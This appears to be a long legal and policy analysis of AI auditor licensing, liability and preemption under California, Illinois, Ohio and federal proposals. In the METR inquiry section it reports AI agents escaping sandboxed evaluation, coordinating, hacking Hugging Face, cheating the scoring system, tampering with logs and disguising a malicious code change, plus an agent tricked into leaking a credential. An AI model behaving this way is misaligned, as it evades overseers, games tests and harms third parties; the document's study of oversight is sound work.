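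The relevance clause seems to cover this kind of case. It applies to any action alleging that the development or use of AI caused harm, whether the plaintiff is an injured person or the state. Connecticut's pilot does the opposite, keeping evidence of verification out of the state's own enforcement cases.

However, neither OpenAI nor any other company has an audit that could satisfy the clause. SB 813 passed as an ordinary bill, so it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the agency could not yet have identified a standard under it in November 2026. The attack also came two months before Newsom signed the law. If an outside firm had reviewed OpenAI's safeguards before July, either side could try to use that review, but only under the ordinary rules of evidence.

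The clause could still become relevant if the case lasts for years. It sets no deadline for the audit, and California courts generally apply new rules of evidence at later trials unless doing so would change the legal consequences of past conduct. If OpenAI passed an audit under an identified standard in 2028 and the case went to trial in 2029, the audit would be weak evidence of how the company isolated its agents in July 2026. It would be more useful if the state asked for a court order controlling OpenAI's future conduct, because the judge would then want to know whether the company had fixed the problem.

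The audit's scope would matter a great deal. The agents attacked from inside an evaluation, so a review of how OpenAI approves models for public release might not have covered the safeguards that failed. The clause would make even that audit relevant if the audit followed an identified standard, because the clause no longer requires an audit of the system that caused the harm. The state's lawyers would then have to explain to the judge or jury why the audit proved so little.

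## Autumn 2026: who pays, controls and answers for the verifiers

A developer that shows a jury a clean audit is asking the jury to trust the auditor. Opposing lawyers can ask who chose the auditor, who paid, what the developer let the auditor see, and whether the auditor hopes for more work. If jurors dislike the answers, they can disregard the audit.

The verifier's quality would have mattered even more under the first version of SB 813, because a certificate would have carried the same immunity whether or not the verifier had been careful. The best recent evidence about how independent an outside reviewer can be comes from the attack over which California is suing OpenAI.

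### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software by exploiting its flaws. Each agent had its own sealed environment. About 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating on any ExploitGym task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

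OpenAI was slow to realize that it was responsible. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. It found evidence implicating its own agents only on July 20, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A verifier that relied on OpenAI to report incidents would not have learned of the attack until a week after the peak.

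OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days there and took no payment, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their inquiry mostly covered July 7 to 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

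Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out further limits. OpenAI had first planned for two days on site and invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A certificate covering only the models a developer sells would therefore not have applied to it.

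The agents had produced far more text than three people could read in six days, so the investigators used AI models to analyze it. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), this took about $400,000 worth of model usage, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

The AI analysis was sometimes too lenient. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The model analyzing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second model review the case, it suggested that the first model might have overstated the problem. METR itself disclosed the example and found no sign that either model was deliberately lying.

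The inquiry was still valuable because it revealed hundreds of attackers where people had assumed there were one or two. METR reported that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those the report noted. The report seems too damaging to support one LessWrong reader's argument that a company able to redact a report and refuse future visits has editorial control over it. But OpenAI did decide which week the investigators could examine and how long they could stay. In court, their findings would be good evidence of what the agents did that week and weak evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate now.

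### The pressure to stay welcome

METR took no fee, so an ordinary rule about auditors' pay would not have affected its relationship with OpenAI, but it did need access. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which can decide whether to work with them again, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, had heard the same from evaluators. One version she quoted was "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

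Pressure of this kind is hard to expose on the witness stand because it can weaken a report without introducing a false statement. An evaluator who would never falsify a result might still accept a narrower scope, leave out an awkward question, or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The signatories also want companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with as much access as the company's own safety staff. Admitting several groups may be the most useful of these remedies, since an evaluator is less likely to soften a finding that a rival could publish.

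Companies reasonably worry about giving evaluators wider access, because evaluators can be hacked. In August METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder had persuaded one of its AI agents to reveal a credential for a developer's models, and had then used the models for three weeks. The usage would have cost METR about $600,000 if the developer had not provided free access. METR did not notice, partly because its normal work involves heavy usage and frequent spurious errors. The intruder reached only publicly available models, but a verifier with access to unreleased ones would be a much more attractive target.

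### Bond-rating agencies before 2008

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI auditing could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, the banks that put together mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies, and a bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies before hiring the most favorable one. Many investors could buy only bonds with high ratings, so an agency that refused to give a high rating lost business to a competitor. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a federal body, reported that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

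The prospect of the next contract gave the agencies enough reason to issue good ratings, even without a contract that paid them more for doing so. SB 813 prohibits payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but it leaves developers free to choose a different verifier next time. The problem may be worse in frontier AI, where a verifier could have only four or five potential clients and losing one could mean losing a quarter of its income.

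Investors also learned fairly quickly that the ratings were wrong, because homeowners stopped paying their mortgages. A verifier could misjudge the risk of a catastrophe for ten years before anything happened to reveal the mistake.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A large field experiment in India tested a similar arrangement.

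### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years, randomly placing 233 of 473 factories under new rules and leaving the rest under the old ones.

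Under the new rules, the experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited some of the factories without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

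The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with bond ratings. But the experiment tested random assignment, the pooled fee and repeat visits together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A state that adopted only the pool might see a much smaller improvement.

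The repeat visits are the hardest part to copy for AI. Two technicians who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar numbers, but teams trying to get past a model's safeguards may get different results because one is more skilled. A disagreement therefore wouldn't show that either team was dishonest. A state could still give a second team the same model and the first team's records, and ask it to repeat a sample of the tests.

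Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, while California has a handful of frontier developers. With three verifiers and five developers, even random assignment would soon send a verifier back to a company it had already audited. Gujarat's regulator also received every report and could punish a factory that broke the pollution limit. Under AB 1405, only the company has to receive the audit report, so an honest audit might have no such effect.

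The main lesson probably does carry over, as an invented example suggests. A developer pays a verifier $4 million a year and would replace it after a harsh report, so a lenient report is worth $20 million to the verifier over five years. The state rechecks one audit in five and always catches a false one. It then revokes the verifier's license, and the verifier loses $80 million in business. The expected penalty is $16 million, which is less than the lenient report is worth. If the state assigns the work and the money comes from a pool, the verifier gains nothing by being lenient, and even occasional rechecks should deter it.

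A pool would not have changed METR's position, since it was taking no money. For evaluators like METR, a legal right of access, with a scope the company can't choose, would matter more than a different source of fees.

### Who can sue a careless verifier

The threat of a lawsuit could also keep verifiers honest. The obvious precedent is *Hanberry v. Hearst*, a 1969 California case about *Good Housekeeping*'s seal. The court let a woman who said she had chosen her shoes because of the seal sue for negligent misrepresentation. It did not let her hold the magazine strictly liable as if it had made the shoes, so she had to prove that the magazine was at fault.

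A customer who chose an AI product because of its certificate could make the same argument, but the hospital patient couldn't, because she didn't rely on a certificate and had probably never heard of the model.

She would have a stronger argument under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older summary of American case law that California courts follow. Under that section, someone who agrees to perform a service for a client can owe a duty to third parties whose physical safety depends on it. The duty applies if carelessness increases the danger, if the person took over a duty that the client owed to the third party, or if someone was hurt because the client relied on the work. In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994), a California appeals court applied this rule to a plumbing association that had listed substandard pipe as meeting its standards.

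The patient would argue that the developer released the model because the verifier had approved it. The verifier would reply that it had only reported test results and that the developer made the decision. The patient's case would be strongest if the verifier had certified the model as ready for release, and weaker if it had written a report without a clear verdict, as SB 813 permits. She would also need to prove that a careful verifier would have found the flaw and that its warning would have stopped the attack.

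People who lose only money would find it harder to sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), the California Supreme Court refused to make accountants liable for ordinary negligence to everyone who relies on a company's audited accounts. But it allowed the people an auditor intended to influence to sue for negligent misrepresentation. An appeals court later used that exception to let California's public employees' pension fund sue the rating agencies over investments that had collapsed.

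The enacted laws in California, Connecticut and Illinois apparently leave these liability questions to the ordinary rules. Ohio's HB 628 might unintentionally protect verifiers, because its presumption applies when a product was verified, whoever the defendant is. A verifier sued over its own mistake could perhaps rely on the certificate it wrongly issued. Suing the state for approving a bad verifier would probably fail in California, where section 818.4 of the Government Code generally protects public bodies from liability for discretionary licensing decisions.

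Full liability could drive verifiers away. In California a careless defendant can owe all of a plaintiff's economic losses, but only its own share of the damages for suffering. If a jury awarded the patient $10 million for medical care and lost earnings and $5 million for suffering, and assigned 10% of the blame to the verifier, she could collect up to $10.5 million from the verifier. The verifier could then seek a contribution from the developer, but a small nonprofit might go under before recovering the money.

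Rating agencies faced such a risk in 2010, when Congress repealed a rule that had protected them from one kind of liability for ratings printed in bond prospectuses. The agencies refused to let issuers print their ratings, although federal rules required some prospectuses to include them. Within days, Securities and Exchange Commission staff agreed not to enforce that requirement, and the agencies kept selling ratings without taking on the new liability.

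A state could require verifiers to carry insurance and could cap their liability for honest mistakes, but not for knowingly false reports. It would also need to watch for contracts in which the developer promises to pay any damages the verifier owes. Such a promise would ensure that victims were paid, but it would give the verifier another reason to keep the developer happy.

### Newsom's September order

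Governor Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, nine days after SB 813. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and to finish preparing the auditor registry and start operating it by December 1, 2027. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the order as moving some deadlines up by about a year, which is only roughly right. The order doesn't change the 2029 start of AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors.

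The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting national experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It had to address at least four ideas:

- Large frontier developers would have IVOs on site to conduct periodic audits and evaluations.
- IVOs would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
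- Frontier models would have a "kill switch", which an IVO would keep checking.
- Developers would have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The last idea was a direct response to the summer's attacks. SB 53 requires reports mainly when someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes, so hacking by runaway agents might not have to be reported, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

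Outside audits and a shutdown mechanism were both in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would also have clarified developers' legal liability, which is not among the four ideas in the order. The order imposes no duty on developers, because the governor needs the Legislature to do that.

### The November recommendations

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Four experts advised on it, including Hadfield, who had also advised on SB 813. The others were Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who study technology policy, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

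The state would set minimum safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would replace SB 813's voluntary arrangement less than three months after the bill became law. It also improves on the September order's idea of letting an IVO decide whether the standards for checking developers' documents were adequate.

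Under the proposal, the state would license IVOs and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or technical competence. The IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency. An IVO would therefore have much less freedom to please a developer by withholding findings from the state. In Illinois, by contrast, state officials receive a copy that the developer has redacted.

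The report also suggests that officials consider assigning IVOs to developers, as the experimenters did in Gujarat. This would depart from Hadfield and Clark's original design, in which private regulators compete for customers. If the state chose the IVO, developers couldn't pick a lenient one, but verifiers would also have less incentive to find faster or cheaper ways to do the same work. The state could preserve some competition by giving more assignments to the verifiers whose findings were most often confirmed when others repeated their work.

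Another recommendation would put a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive, even though the state is trying to encourage verification. It also would not solve METR's problem, because running a developer's private model requires the developer's cooperation, however much computing power the verifier has.

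Neither the governor's list of main proposals nor CalMatters' longer one includes immunity, a presumption or any other protection from lawsuits. As in Illinois, California would not need to offer such protection to encourage verification, because verification would be mandatory. A developer that violated a state standard could face a presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code if the standard was meant to prevent the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered.

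The hospital patient might not benefit from section 669, because the report covers only catastrophic risks. The report argues that once the state has a system of licensed auditors, extending it to other harms will be easier.

### The shutdown power

Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order a halt, provided they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

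This would fill a gap in every scheme based on certificates, since a verifier can withdraw a certificate but can't stop a model from running. The evidence would often come from verifiers, so their independence would matter even more. An IVO that depended on a developer might hesitate to report something that could shut down its client's main product. One that feared blame for missing a catastrophe might raise the alarm too often. A mistaken shutdown could injure people, for instance if hospitals were using the model to monitor patients.

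The power would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack peaked. The report recommends cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Outsiders continuously running checks inside the company might have caught the agents sooner, if they could see research models as well as products.

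Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority." CalMatters' account of his statement doesn't mention verification. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but didn't endorse every proposal. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

### Minimal compliance and scarce expertise

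Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing, which companies can use to reassure the public without really looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

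Both concerns are plausible, and how much each matters depends on what the law requires. If the law requires an annual audit, a company can buy a short one. It has much less room to cut corners if its model must withstand two weeks of attacks by a team the state chooses, though it may still do nothing beyond that. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Publication would make superficial audits easier to spot, but some details of how to defeat a safeguard would have to stay secret.

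CDT's guidelines for policymakers recommend that assessment teams include people with expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and that audits examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology. In the hospital case, auditors would need to ask why managers released the model three weeks after an engineer's warning and whether anyone lost a bonus for a delay, because testing the model could not reveal either.

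Even the technical part is uncertain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors want, that how people will use a system is hard to predict, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. ExploitGym illustrates the first problem. A LessWrong reader pointed out METR's estimate that the intended flaw could not be exploited in roughly 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs. An agent facing one of those tasks could succeed only by finding another way in, so its score might be poor evidence of the skill the test was supposed to measure.

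Few people can do this work, as trade groups in California and Illinois have complained. Hadfield and Clark argue that a guaranteed market would attract investment in testing and in the people to do it. That is likely in the long run, and Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028, should already create some demand. But many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and they would bring their old loyalties to any verifier that hired them. AB 1405 bars them from related audits of a former employer for only 12 months.

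AI can help a small staff do more work, as it did for METR, but the staff then depends on models that may rate other models too leniently. Using a different company's model would reduce that risk, and LessWrong readers asked why METR had not done so. However, the developer under investigation would have to let a competitor's model read its confidential records. A state that wants verifiers to use independent tools would probably have to write permission for that access into the law.

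## Federal law and the reach of state protections, 2025 to 2026

A state can decide what a safety certificate does in lawsuits under its own law, but it can't control a court that applies another state's law or block a claim that Congress created. Because developers sell frontier models in every state, these limits make one state's protection much less useful to them.

### One certified model and injuries in three states

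Suppose Ohio enacts HB 628, and an Ohio-licensed IVO verifies a model from a California developer. An attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital chain, and the delays injure one patient in Ohio, one in Illinois and one in California. All three sue for negligence in their home states.

Each court follows its own state's method of choosing which law applies. Ohio and Illinois courts start with the law of the place where the injury happened, and depart from it only if another state has a closer connection to the dispute. The Ohio patient therefore has to overcome HB 628's presumption against liability, while the Illinois patient faces no such presumption and the certificate is ordinary evidence of care in her case. California courts compare the interests of the states whose laws conflict. The court there would almost certainly apply California law, because the third patient, her injury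 and the developer are all in California, and Ohio's only connection is that it licensed the verifier.

The Ohio patient could also sue in California because the developer is based there, but the presumption would probably still apply. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler LLC* (2010), the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma time limit to bar a claim over asbestos exposure in Oklahoma, even though the injured man had since moved to California. *Rowe v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (2007) is an even closer precedent. Michigan at the time barred most lawsuits over drugs that federal regulators had approved, and New Jersey's highest court applied that bar when a Michigan resident sued a New Jersey drug maker in New Jersey.

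The Constitution doesn't generally require one state to defer to another in this way. In *Pacific Employers Insurance Co. v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939), the US Supreme Court let California compensate a worker injured there, even though a Massachusetts statute made the Massachusetts compensation system his only remedy.

In practice, a developer's protection depends mostly on where people get hurt. Ohio has about 3.5% of the country's population. If claims arise in proportion, a shield that eliminated nine tenths of the Ohio claims would save about $1.3 million a year for the developer that expected to pay $40 million a year in misuse claims. The same shield in California would save about $4 million. Certification would cost that developer $10 million, so it would pay for itself only if the states offering the shield accounted for more than a quarter of all claims. A developer can't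 solve this by contract, because it can choose the governing law in its agreements with customers but has no agreement with a hospital patient.

A state's evidence rules apply in even fewer cases than its presumptions, because courts usually use their own evidence rules, whichever state's law governs the claim. Many of these suits would also be in federal court, since the patient and the developer often come from different states. Federal Rule of Evidence 302 requires federal courts to apply a state's presumption when state law governs the claim. But the federal rules govern relevance in those courts, so the relevance clause in California's SB 813 would probably add nothing there.

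State liability protections do not cover claims under federal law. The Supreme Court explained in *Martinez v. California* (1980) that a state immunity statute does not control a federal civil rights claim, and the same reasoning would apply to federal copyright and job discrimination claims. This wouldn't help the three patients, because there is no general federal law of negligence. Even a company hacked by an AI agent might have no federal claim against the developer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access and excludes claims over negligent software design.

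### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute names the kinds of state law it displaces. It is implied when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for state law. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that remain in force.

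Federal law can block a state lawsuit even when it contains a savings clause. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. The savings clause provided that meeting a federal safety standard did not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law, the rules developed by judges. The Supreme Court still barred the suit, because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints and a verdict for her would have taken that choice away. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, because it saw the federal rules as a minimum that state lawsuits could supplement.

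A federal AI law could therefore displace a state's audit requirement and leave negligence claims alone, or do the reverse.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program funds meant for purposes other than building networks.

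The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but no other agency met the order's March 11 deadline, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June. By then, the Commerce Department had still not published its evaluation of onerous state laws or the notice about broadband money. On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement, which argued that federal law impliedly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

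The administration may have influenced states anyway. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it in May with a weaker law before any court ruled. Virginia's Cliff Hayes blamed the order for his state's delay. The threat to broadband money has since faded. Federal officials announced in August that they had approved all the projects in the program, WVTF reported, but some threat remains because the order concerned money for other uses.

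None of this changed tort law. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws override conflicting state law. An executive order does so only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has granted. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts reconsider a conviction, even to honor the country's treaty obligations. The AI order has a weaker basis than that memorandum, since Congress has passed no statute that displaces state AI law. A court might still strike down a state law that the task force challenged, but on the basis of the Constitution or a federal statute.

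The hospital patient's claim is an especially poor target for the order because it depends on negligence rules that apply to all businesses and that no state wrote to regulate AI.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to fill gaps left by the order. Its legislative framework covered preemption and liability protections and called for a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

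### The RISE Act and immunity for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had already proposed immunity for some AI developers. Her *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers errors that an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish the instructions that shape the product's behavior and a description of its training data, tests and limitations. It must also tell professionals about known failures. It may redact trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety.

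No outside body would check any of this. A developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or willfully. It would also lose it if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure, and that failure caused the injury.

The bill expressly preempts state-law claims that fall within the immunity. If a doctor relies on a chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose, the patient could not sue a developer that met the bill's conditions, even for negligence, but could still sue the doctor for malpractice. The bill would still allow claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The three hospital patients could also still bring their claims, because an attacker who misuses a model is not a professional serving a client.

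State verification laws would also survive, since the bill doesn't restrict them. The bill preserves unrelated state immunities, so a developer could combine its protection with a shield like Ohio's. However, a developer of medical or legal software would have less reason to pay an IVO if it could get stronger protection in all fifty states by publishing documents.

The RISE Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first. Its effective date, December 1, 2025, has already passed.

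### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do almost the opposite. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a Commerce Department official to license competing IVOs, and it would require the largest developers to hire one. The requirement applies to companies that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A lower tier of developers would need only an annual audit of compliance with their own safety frameworks.

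IVOs would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is the kind of public standard Hadfield and Clark wanted, although people could still disagree about how to measure the benefits and risks. IVOs would propose their own methods. They would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the commerce secretary could then suspend the model. Developers that broke the verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

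Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed verifier (IVO) would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for claims of death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The summary lists no protection from lawsuits for developers.

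If a model acting on its own seriously injured 150 patients in forty hospitals, as in one version of the hospital attack, the patients could still sue the developer for negligence. To sue the IVO, they would need facts showing willful misconduct before they could demand any of its records, because the bill postpones such demands until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal. A hospital that lost only money could not sue the IVO at all. If the attack had injured only one patient, the immunity probably wouldn't apply, so an IVO would be easier to sue over a small harm than a very large one.

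Some protection is understandable, since a catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier. The bill also requires Commerce to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified don't reach the required level of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But Hadfield blamed the failure of the credit-rating agencies partly on their protection from liability, and this bill would give IVOs something similar. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill and wanted verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", though this text would hold them accountable almost entirely through their licenses.

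### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so federal audits would probably displace those Illinois requires, though a state might argue that an existing duty isn't new. The bill would probably also displace the mandatory testing in California's November proposal.

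Voluntary state schemes would be more likely to survive the federal bill, because they impose no obligation on developers. SB 813, Connecticut's pilot and Ohio's HB 628, which only rewards developers, could all remain in force. The federal bill would therefore displace one state's duty to undergo an audit while leaving in place another state's protection for companies that choose one. AB 1405 regulates auditors, who fall outside the federal bill's definition of a developer. However, it covers audits of compliance with state law, so there would be less to audit if SB 53 no longer applied.

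Ordinary negligence claims should also survive, because the FRONTIER Act's savings clause preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. But the clause doesn't mention common-law remedies, which a House draft from June 2026 expressly left unchanged, according to McGuireWoods. The clause also limits only the section on state laws, so a developer could still argue, relying on *Geier*, that a verdict against it conflicts with the rest of the act. That argument seems weak because the bill doesn't give a developer the right to release a model that its IVO has approved, and a court would more likely follow *Wyeth*.

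The preemption clause may change. On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that replaces it with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the full text was still unpublished. The new wording would help Illinois and California, but courts would need a way to compare state and federal laws. For example, a state's annual audit might be stricter than the federal assessment on access to records but weaker on auditors' qualifications.

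In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It too will lapse in January unless Congress acts first, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the revised version.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic offered Congress another model in a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the draft's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, but they would need no license and could certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

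Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. California's Senate staff had made much the same objection to MROs, even though MROs needed state approval. Bullock also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including by giving auditors better access to information, and called it reasonable overall.

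Anthropic's draft federal bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including required audits like Illinois's, but would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Its effect on voluntary schemes such as SB 813 is less clear. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to rewrite the preemption clause to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical post in the newsletter thezvi, includes his full response.

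Cimino also said the draft preserves state common law on liability, so the hospital patients could apparently still seek damages. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, in comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft would keep state courts from ordering a developer to suspend a model. Only a federal court could do so, at the Commerce Department's request, and only to prevent an imminent catastrophe. By October, eight states were asking courts to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the draft would weaken lawsuits like these.

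The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Cimino described the draft as a basis for discussion and said it left out some of what Anthropic wants. Nobody had introduced it as a bill when Politico published it.

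### The White House accord

While Congress considered these proposals, the administration persuaded AI companies to promise outside audits voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models, form internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls, and have a board committee oversee this work. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

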